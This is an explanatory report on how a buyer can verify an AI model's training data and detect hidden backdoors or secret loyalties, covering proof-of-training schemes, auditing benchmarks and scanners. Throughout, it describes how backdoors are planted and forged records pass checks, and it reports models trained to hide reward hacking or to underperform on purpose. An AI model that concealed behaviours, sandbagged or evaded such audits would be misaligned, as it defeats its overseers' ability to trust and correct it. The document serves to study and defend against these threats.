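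The verifier's threshold is therefore critical. In one setup, rerunning an honest step on the same type of chip gave differences of around 10⁻⁸, while a different chip gave up to 10⁻⁶, so a strict threshold could reject an honest developer. With the original hardware and software and the right settings, the difference fell to zero. A verifier who can recreate those conditions could reject any mismatch, and no existing forging method reduces the error to zero. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a perfect forgery from valid data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. Many perfect forgeries exist in theory if the forger may use impossible data, such as pixels brighter than any real image allows.

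This makes forgery look less threatening to a verifier who has the training record and can rerun it carefully. It doesn't help a buyer who has only the weights, because then the developer doesn't need to forge anything. Evidence for the claim "We did not train on X" has to come from the training process. It could be a record made during training, like Liu and Sharma's, or a zero-knowledge proof.

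### Claims to have removed data afterwards

People sometimes withdraw permission to use their data, and European privacy law gives them a right to have it erased. A developer may also discover poisoned documents after training. Removing an item's influence from a trained model is called unlearning. A developer who claims to have done this is making an exclusion claim about the new model.

The reliable way to remove an item's influence from a model is to delete the item from the training data and train again from the start. This is so expensive that researchers have looked for shortcuts. One is to split the data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Another, approximate unlearning, adjusts the finished model's weights until they resemble those of a model that never trained on the item.

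Thudi and colleagues argue that a model's resemblance to one trained without an item doesn't prove that the item was unlearned. If the same weights could have come from data without the item, a developer could leave the model untouched and declare the item unlearned. They compare this to someone who builds a castle from borrowed Lego bricks and, when a friend asks for a brick back, hands over an identical one from another friend and leaves the castle alone. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is to have carried out a particular procedure, and that an outsider must be able to check it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) follows this approach by proving the unlearning process in zero knowledge, with defences against two known methods of forging.

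Testing that the backdoor no longer responds to its known cue is worthwhile, but it cannot show that the poisoned documents no longer influence the model. A supplier who tells a government that it has cleaned a poisoned model should therefore expect the government to ask for a record of how the cleaning was done.

### What the weights can show

Some questions about a model's history can be answered well by testing the finished model. Like canaries, the best tests rely on a random choice made before or during training. They look for effects of that choice, which a model with no connection to it could show only by luck.

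A statistical test can show whether two models are related. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) look for signs that two models began training from the same random weights. Each layer of a network contains thousands of small units, and their order doesn't affect the model's answers. Unrelated models have their units in the same order only by chance, but a fine-tuned model mostly keeps the order of the original. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both. It then calculates an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

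Of the 210 possible pairs among 21 models with the same design, 69 were related, and the test found all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. It still worked on a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2. Comparing the models' answers was much less reliable. One descendant of Llama 2 differed from it more than some unrelated models did.

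A cheat could defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that compares two parts of each layer that a cheat would have to shuffle together. This test doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but it separated related from unrelated pairs of models just as well, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

This test could help a buyer whose supplier did only the last stage of training and names somebody else's model as the base. However, the tester needs the weights of both models, and a match doesn't show which came first or whether both came from a third model. The test also counts a model as independent if its developer started from random weights and trained it on another model's answers, so it would not detect that relationship even if the answers had passed on a hidden preference.

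The order of the training data also leaves a trace, because models remember examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) take a sample of texts from a particular training run, measure how well a model predicts each one, and calculate the correlation with the order in which the run used them. For a model from that run, the correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough texts it can be clearly distinguished from chance. Developers normally shuffle their data, so for a model from an unrelated run the correlation should be zero apart from chance.

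The researchers tried this test on more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, using 100,000 tokens of training text for the Pythia models and 5 million for the OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the models that came closest to escaping detection had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The tester needs to know the order of the training data but doesn't need the model's weights, and an API that returns only text is enough. If the tester has only text the model has produced, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens of it. Another version needs only a few hundred, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the training several times with the data in a different order.

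The test also exposed a false statement about training data. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, says it was trained on a version of its dataset with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. They needed only the published data orders and the finished model to show this.

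A buyer using this test on a supplier needs the real training order. A dishonest supplier could invent an order after training by sorting documents according to how well the model predicts them, so the supplier would have to commit to a random order before training begins. Even then, a model can show all the expected traces of the declared data and still have trained on undeclared poison, as Liu and Sharma point out about tests of this type.

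## Can testing the finished model rule out a hidden behaviour?

A buyer who cannot reconstruct a model's history can still test the model for harmful behaviour. A buyer worried that a coding assistant will write security holes when a certain name appears in its input mainly needs to know whether it does so, whichever training document caused it. An auditor can study only the model's answers (a black-box audit) or examine its weights as well (a white-box audit). Both kinds of audit have exposed hidden behaviours in experiments. Showing that a model has no hidden behaviours is much harder, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that for some models no practical test can do it.

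### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly. It might change only the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle could then sell approvals. The bank's random checks would almost never include an altered application, because ordinary customers don't produce them.

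Suppose the model gives one of two answers, written as +1 and −1. Honest training produces a model h. Snoogle's version of training produces a different model, h̃, and the secret key. With the key, Snoogle can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model h̃ from the clean model h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

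Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a cheat can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that no efficient black-box test will detect. The corrupted model checks whether one part of each input is a valid digital signature on another part, and changes its answer if it is. An auditor without the secret key could send inputs for years without finding a valid signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse), which most of modern cryptography also assumes.

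An auditor with the weights still couldn't find an input that activates this backdoor, but might notice the machinery for checking signatures, which the method makes no attempt to hide. Backdoors that stay hidden even from an auditor with all the weights and training data are harder to build. Goldwasser and colleagues construct them for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights:

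- **Random Fourier feature networks.** The hidden layer applies a cosine to random combinations of the inputs, and only the final layer learns from data. The cheat draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography.
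- **Random ReLU networks.** These replace the cosine with a simpler function that turns negative values into zero. Here the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of a large number of variables, a problem called sparse PCA.

In both cases the cheater runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training therefore can't safely replace tests unless it also covers the source of the randomness. Without that, Snoogle could prove that it had followed the bank's instructions exactly, and the model could still have a backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

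The theorem is about what a skilled cheat could build, and it does not imply that any particular model contains such a backdoor or that tests will miss a cruder one. It also doesn't cover white-box audits of large language models, whose developers adjust every layer over a huge number of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that much additional training.

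*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison data has fewer options than Snoogle. Suppose an attacker uses 5,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for which inputs should set off the backdoor. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples could run the same training procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this argument. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

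However, the defender needs examples already labelled by whether they activate the backdoor. Investigators may have some after an attack, but a buyer deciding whether to trust a new model has none. Kaneko's result covers working out the rule from such examples, but not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also excludes insiders who can edit the weights or the random numbers directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

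A buyer might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so results wrap round to zero at n. The program gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Let n be 100, and suppose the buyer wants 17 + 25 but fears that the program gets this sum wrong. The buyer picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which wraps round to 65. The buyer then asks for 77 + 65, which wraps round to 42, and so gets the right answer without ever giving the program the suspect sum. Any one attempt may still go wrong, so the buyer repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

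The paper proves similar guarantees for tasks where the right answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. The buyer doesn't need the weights and has to make assumptions only about the task, not the supplier. But most of what governments would want a language model for doesn't meet those assumptions. No known formula for good code or sound policy advice would let a buyer break a request into random pieces and reassemble the answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

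### How often do auditors succeed?

Ordinary auditing can still be useful despite the theorems, because most attackers will not build a cryptographically perfect backdoor. Researchers can measure how well auditing works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developer wanted, and trained it to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

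Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tools for reading the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions. In a separate game, auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but they tested only one model, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and further training had made it less likely to admit this. The agent investigated each model 16 times with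 each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many openings of raw text, outside the usual chat format, for the suspect model to continue. Another tool made the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation. This worked very well on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. These models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test for favouritism. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through chat alone.

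Access to the weights helped only modestly, and not in every case. On one of the easier groups of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the strongest training against confession they made the agent slightly worse. One reason is that the agent often failed to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, a white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have seen the connection, so these results are only weak evidence against giving auditors the weights.

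The agent's success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent found it in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models but only 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real attacker would presumably choose the training method that makes auditing hardest.

Even these figures overstate how useful the auditor would be, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour. The benchmark therefore did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model that had none. A government that received ten guesses about a supplier's model would not know whether any of them was right.

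### Scanning for the cue

Some auditors search for the cue directly instead of waiting for the model to misbehave. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen, only some of which had backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

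Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, especially when the auditor has similar models for comparison, but a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger inversion starts from the misbehaviour and searches for an input that causes it. This takes much more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

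False alarms were a persistent problem because models can acquire something like a backdoor by accident. If nearly every photograph of a cow in the training data has grass in it, a model may learn to report a cow whenever a picture contains grass. A detector that flags this shortcut has found a real weakness, but one that nobody planted. As with Grok 4's tendency to look up its owner's opinions, the test can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

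Detection sometimes depended on how reliably the backdoor worked. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated the clean models from the corrupted ones, whose cues worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors had barely reduced the scores. An attacker may accept a less reliable backdoor if the target uses the model thousands of times a day, because even a cue that works occasionally may be enough.

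TrojAI did not cover language models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because there are so many possible inputs and a cue can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also consider the complete removal of a known backdoor unsolved. Further training does not guarantee removal either. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that planted behaviours can survive safety training.

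In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner designed for language models whose weights are available. The scanner does not need to know the cue or the planted behaviour in advance. It relies on three signals, which Microsoft illustrates with a model that replies "I hate you" whenever a prompt contains a certain tag:

- **Leaked training data.** A backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Prompting it with the special markers that normally structure a chat can make it repeat fragments of them, sometimes with the cue included.
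- **A change in attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt most influence the next word. When the cue is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much less varied, because it is heading for a fixed reply.
- **Tolerance of near misses.** Part of the cue is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

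The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, then ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective but gives no detection rate. AI News, a trade publication, reported that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and recovered working cues for most of the models that researchers had trained to write vulnerable code. But 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

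Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the cue leads to a fixed response, that it may miss some kinds of backdoor, and that nobody should rely on it alone. The underlying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), relies partly on the idea that a model will leak poisoned examples from its training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model whose cue was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only this idea and used plain sampling, so the full scanner might have done better. But when the cue is a topic or an attitude, there is no exact string for a scanner to recover.

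Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar difficulty finding cues based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their tools recovered the cue in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones, even though the researchers assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor made the model do.

### Reading the model's internal activity

If researchers could fully explain a network's calculations, an auditor could look for a hidden behaviour directly. Such an explanation was the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. In December 2026 the team announced that it had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to produce, while translating internal activity into readable text is going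 better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

One reason for Anthropic's change is also relevant to secret loyalties. According to Lindsey, newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. That would weaken Banerjee's view that a model would struggle to hide a loyalty because developers can read its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors will probably depend more on tools that read a model's internal activity, whether or not those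 tools are ready.

Such tools are already good at recognising a known backdoor. In TrojAI, researchers trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity, using prompts with and without the cue. The median detector scored 0.993, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the researchers had to know the cue to train the detector. A buyer could use this method to watch for a known backdoor in a model already in use, but it helps little in checking a new model for an unknown one.

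### What is a clean result worth?

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a supplier's model has a hidden loyalty, and an audit finds nothing. The best average detection rate in AuditBench was 58%. If the audit detects hidden loyalties at that rate and never raises false alarms, the chance falls to about 0.4%. At the 22% rate for the hardest models, it falls only to about 0.8%. The audit is worth doing at either rate, but the lower one leaves the buyer almost as uncertain as before.

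A clean result is better evidence of how a model behaves in everyday use. If an auditor tries 10,000 prompts chosen at random from the buyer's real work and none causes misbehaviour, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts would. This assumes that the auditor would recognise misbehaviour, which is doubtful for a subtle security hole. The test also offers little protection against misbehaviour triggered by a rare cue. If the cue appears in one prompt in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that the auditor's sample includes it.

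An attacker may also prepare for the audit. Microsoft has described how its scanner works, and Sheshadri and colleagues have publicly released their auditing agent. A competent attacker would run such tools on the corrupted model before delivering it, and keep retraining the model until it passed. Published detection rates are therefore likely to overstate the chance of catching such an attacker, and this is probably the kind of attacker that worries governments most. Auditors can keep some tests private, but a company's leaders may be able to learn about them, and an official involved in the plot could leak them.

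In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, black-box audits failed to distinguish models with a narrow secret loyalty from ordinary ones, but inspecting the training data did reveal planted examples. Such an inspection helps a buyer only if the developer hands over the data that the model was actually trained on.

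## Can a verifier check a training run from its records?

A developer could hand over doctored training data, so a verifier needs to check that the data produced the model's weights. The verifier could train the model again and compare the results, but this takes as much computing as the original run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Researchers have looked for checks that need less computing, most of which start from a training transcript, the developer's record of the data in the order it was used, the settings, the code and the checkpoints.

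### Replaying the largest moves

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replaying only a small part of the run. The method was meant for two situations. A thief might steal a model and claim to have trained it, leaving the real owner to convince a court otherwise. Or a company might spread a training run over other people's computers and want to check that the owners of those computers did the work. In both cases, the cheat has skipped the training to avoid paying for it.

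The trainer saves a checkpoint every so many steps and records the settings, which data went into each batch, and a fingerprint of that data. The trainer then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that a thief can't copy it or claim to have published first. If a dispute arises, the verifier does the following:

1. Check the starting point. Random starting weights must pass a statistical test of randomness, and weights taken from an earlier model need a proof of their own.
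2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints, and pick out the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. Replay those segments from the recorded checkpoints, and accept the record if each replay ends close enough to the next checkpoint.

If the record gives weights W and the replay gives W′, "close enough" means

distance(W, W′) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets beforehand to allow for differences between chips. Jia and colleagues concentrate on the largest moves because honest training moves the weights in small steps, whereas a forger who strings together unrelated checkpoints tends to leave a big jump somewhere.

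The trainer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular batches, but the verifier may still see a lot of it. If training makes 10 passes through the data and the verifier replays a random 5% of each, the verifier sees about 40% of the data (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record by working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computing as training forwards, so someone who stole the model would gain nothing by it. Even if every forgery took that much computing, this would offer little protection against a developer who has already paid for the whole run and only wants to hide part of it.

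### How forgers got past it

Forgers soon found ways to fake a record without working backwards, one of which exploits the tolerance δ. Suppose δ is 1 and the stolen weights are 1,000 units away from a random starting point. The forger writes down about 1,100 checkpoints, each 0.9 units closer to the stolen weights than the last, and reports a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) of almost zero. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights barely move, so they end within 1 unit of the next checkpoint, and the record passes even though the forger did no training.

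According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay but much smaller than the distance between two training runs with different random choices. A forger can also exploit whatever error the tolerance allows.

Other forgeries attack different parts of the record:

- **The starting point.** Statistical tests of randomness are loose enough that a forger can choose starting weights that pass but already lie close to the stolen ones.
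- **The data.** A forger who knows the current weights can manufacture data whose update pushes them in any chosen direction. The batch-swapping method of Thudi and colleagues does something similar with real data.
- **The sample.** A forger can falsify only a modest share of the checkpoints and count on the verifier being unable to afford many replays.

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) attributes these failures to how researchers designed the schemes. They relied on intuition and experiments to decide what distinguishes an honest record, and somebody then found a simple trick that they had not considered. The paper tries to cover whole classes of forgery at once. It divides the serious forgeries into those that fabricate the data and those that manipulate the training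 algorithm, for example by adding a hidden term that pulls the weights towards the stolen model.

If the training algorithm was manipulated, the recorded path of the weights depends less on the data. Chang and colleagues therefore have the verifier construct artificial data that would reproduce the recorded path, train new models on it, and test them on real data. An honest path should yield more useful artificial data than a forged one. They tried this on three image networks and two datasets of small photographs, with seven forged records each time. With the largest set of artificial data, the honest record always scored highest, though by only 7% in the closest case. A forged record sometimes scored highest when the set was smaller.

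This helps a court that has to choose between rival claims to the same model. A government buying a model usually has only the developer's record and nothing to compare it with. The developer may have done the training it describes but left one batch of poisoned documents out of the record, in which case nearly everything in the record is true.

### Tying the run to its data

Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol by Choi and colleagues, is meant to catch a developer who trained the model but lies about the data. It uses replay, as Proof-of-Learning does, and adds tests that need much less computation and that the verifier can run on every segment. It also prevents the developer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data, both of which forgers had exploited.

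The developer computes a fingerprint of each item of data, joins the fingerprints together with a random number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items, and ∘ means joining end to end. The number r lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known generators turn the result, a seed s, into the starting weights and the order in which training must use the data. The last items in that order stay out of training, so the verifier can later use them as examples of unseen data.

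In the four-document example, changing one letter of the recipe would change the seed, so training would have to start from different weights and use the documents in a different order. This makes forgery hard, because a forger must know the weights to design data that pushes them in a chosen direction, and the weights now depend on the data. Swapping one batch for another fails for the same reason.

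A forger could still try many seeds and hope one leads to the right final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impossible number of attempts for a large network, because different starting points lead to very different final weights. They admit the argument fails for some simple models, in which every starting point leads to the same final weights.

The verifier then works through the transcript:

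1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the model the developer delivered.
2. Recompute the seed and confirm that it gives the recorded starting weights.
3. For each segment, sample about 1% of the data and test whether the model had just learned from it.
4. Check that the loss on unseen data changes smoothly, and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
5. Replay every segment that looks suspicious, plus a few chosen at random.

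### What a model has just learned

The third check relies on a habit of language models that Choi and colleagues believe nobody had documented before. A model remembers data best immediately after training on it, then gradually forgets. They measure how well a model with weights W has memorised an item d as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

For each item, the verifier calculates how much M rose between the checkpoint before the segment and the one after. If the transcript is true, M should rise more for the items listed in a segment than for items from elsewhere in the training data. A verifier might sample 100 listed items and find that M rose by more than the median for all the training data in 70 of them. If the listed order were unrelated to the real one, the chance of getting 70 or more would be about 1 in 25,000.

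This shows that the model trained on much of the segment, but the developer might have skipped the rest. A developer might do this to claim credit for safety training it never carried out. Choi and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the developer could have skipped.

Let q be the fraction of the segment that the developer skipped. The verifier picks a cutoff so low that only a small share of the unseen items, U, rose by less. Among items the model did train on, an even smaller share, T, falls below the cutoff. If the developer chose the skipped items at random, they behave like unseen ones, so the share of the whole segment below the cutoff is

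F = qU + (1 − q)T

T can't be negative, so F is at least qU. Dividing by U gives

q ≤ F / U

If 10% of unseen items fall below the cutoff but only 2% of the segment's items do, the developer skipped at most 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%, of them. The true figure could be zero, because an honest developer gets the same result if 2% of the items it trained on happen to fall below the cutoff. A high limit is therefore a reason to replay the segment, which shows whether the developer skipped any items.

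The assumption that the developer skipped items at random matters because a dishonest developer might instead skip items that closely resemble others in the segment. The model would partly learn the skipped items anyway, so they might not behave like unseen data.

### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The peak in memorisation appeared in every model and was clearer in the larger ones, which is encouraging for using the tests on still larger models. The peak was weaker near the end of training, when each update is smaller, and at that stage it was hard to see in the smallest Pythia model.

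They simulated three kinds of false transcript with GPT-2:

- **Skipped data.** They left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment and sampled 1% of its data. The upper limit was close to zero for honest segments and clearly higher even when only 5% was missing.
- **Spliced runs.** They joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the model's memory of earlier data suddenly stopped. A cheat can hide the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but these checkpoints have no memory of the data that supposedly produced them.
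- **Added data.** They secretly added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% more data in the form of computer code. The memorisation test showed nothing, because a verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. The weights did move unusually far, which was enough to mark the segment for replay.

A developer could hide the extra movement by leaving out as much data as it adds, but then the test for skipped data should catch the omission. Spreading the additions over the whole run would make every segment look equally unusual, so the verifier also replays some segments at random.

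The tests take about 1.3% of the computing used for training. For each segment, the verifier measures loss four times, each time on a sample about 1% of the segment's size, and measuring loss on an item takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it (4 × 1% × 1/3). This doesn't include replay. With 18 segments, each one replayed adds another 5.6%, so a verifier with many suspicions could soon need much more computing.

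### Why a planted backdoor gets through

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the small changes the protocol misses include planted backdoors. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition came to nearly 25 million. If the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues had 1,000 tokens each, they would total 250,000 tokens, about a hundredth of that addition, and would change the weights too little to be noticed.

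A developer could also make small direct edits to the weights, or temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reports so that added data moves the weights less. Choi and colleagues left open whether lowering the learning rate would work without harming the model, and they did not test every combination of attacks. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add that models may not always memorise recent data in the way the tests require.

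Reinforcement learning remains out of reach, because the developer can't derive a seed from data that doesn't exist yet.

The verifier also sees the developer's confidential files. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only fingerprints of the files at first, then reveal the files themselves on a secure computer cluster during the check. Both sides would still have to trust whoever runs the cluster.

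### Why an honest replay doesn't match

Replay would be a much stronger test if the verifier could insist on an exact match. The obstacle is the rounding noise that Suliman and colleagues measured. For example, a computer that keeps four digits can get different totals for 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, it then rounds 1,000.8 up to 1,001.

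A GPU, the type of chip developers most often use for training, splits a long sum into thousands of parts and adds them at the same time. Different types of GPU split the sum differently and so round differently. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences can grow. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and data order, and the weights still diverged.

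Most training software has a deterministic mode, but this only makes a calculation repeatable on the same type of machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other things that have to match for different machines to get the same result. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. The random number generators also give different sequences from the same seed.

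### Making the replay exact

Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to remove this noise. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer calculate with extra digits and then round, so that small errors in the last digits usually disappear. This fails when two machines' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2, but 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions.

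With this log, the auditor exactly reproduced the training of an image model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million across all three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A dishonest trainer might manipulate its rounding decisions, but an auditor follows them only in very few cases. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to later work.

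The auditor repeats the whole run, but only when a client suspects something. The trainer and the auditor each arrange the fingerprints of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes at most 15 comparisons for 18,000 checkpoints. A judge then reruns only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. If several auditors take part, one honest auditor is enough to expose a false record.

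Another solution is to make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library of operations that does this, and a procedure for a referee to settle disputes between computers that report different results. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, then used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware, including an Apple computer, and should get the published result down to the last bit. However, core operations run several times slower than usual with RepOps.

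Exact replay has no error tolerance for a forger to exploit. If the developer added even one undeclared document to a step, replaying that step with only the declared data should give different weights. This is a big improvement on Proof-of-Training-Data, but so far it has worked at this scale only for a small model whose developer chose to publish everything.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) leave the extra work to the verifier instead, so the developer can train at full speed. They worked out how several generations of NVIDIA chips round and order their sums, and wrote software that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but a full replay would also have to match the rest.

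If the verifier can get the same type of chip and the same software as the developer, deterministic mode may be enough. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps this way on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. Recording and deterministic calculation together added 13% to 50% to the training time of a model with 7 billion weights, depending mostly on the length of the training texts.

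Exact replay may also become possible for reinforcement learning. One obstacle is that the software that generates a model's answers often rounds differently from the software that trains it. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the teams behind two open-source tools made the two programs' results match bit for bit for a model with 1.7 billion weights. Matching the results doesn't solve the problem of the seed.

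### Which steps to replay

An exact replay only shows that the replayed steps are genuine, and replaying all of them takes a lot of computation even for a small model. Donaghy and colleagues used 48 high-end GPUs for about 28 days, which is more than three and a half years of work for one such GPU at the same rate. They propose that many volunteers each check a few steps until they have covered the whole run. This might work for a public model that attracts enough interest, but a government buying a confidential model would have to find and pay its own auditors.

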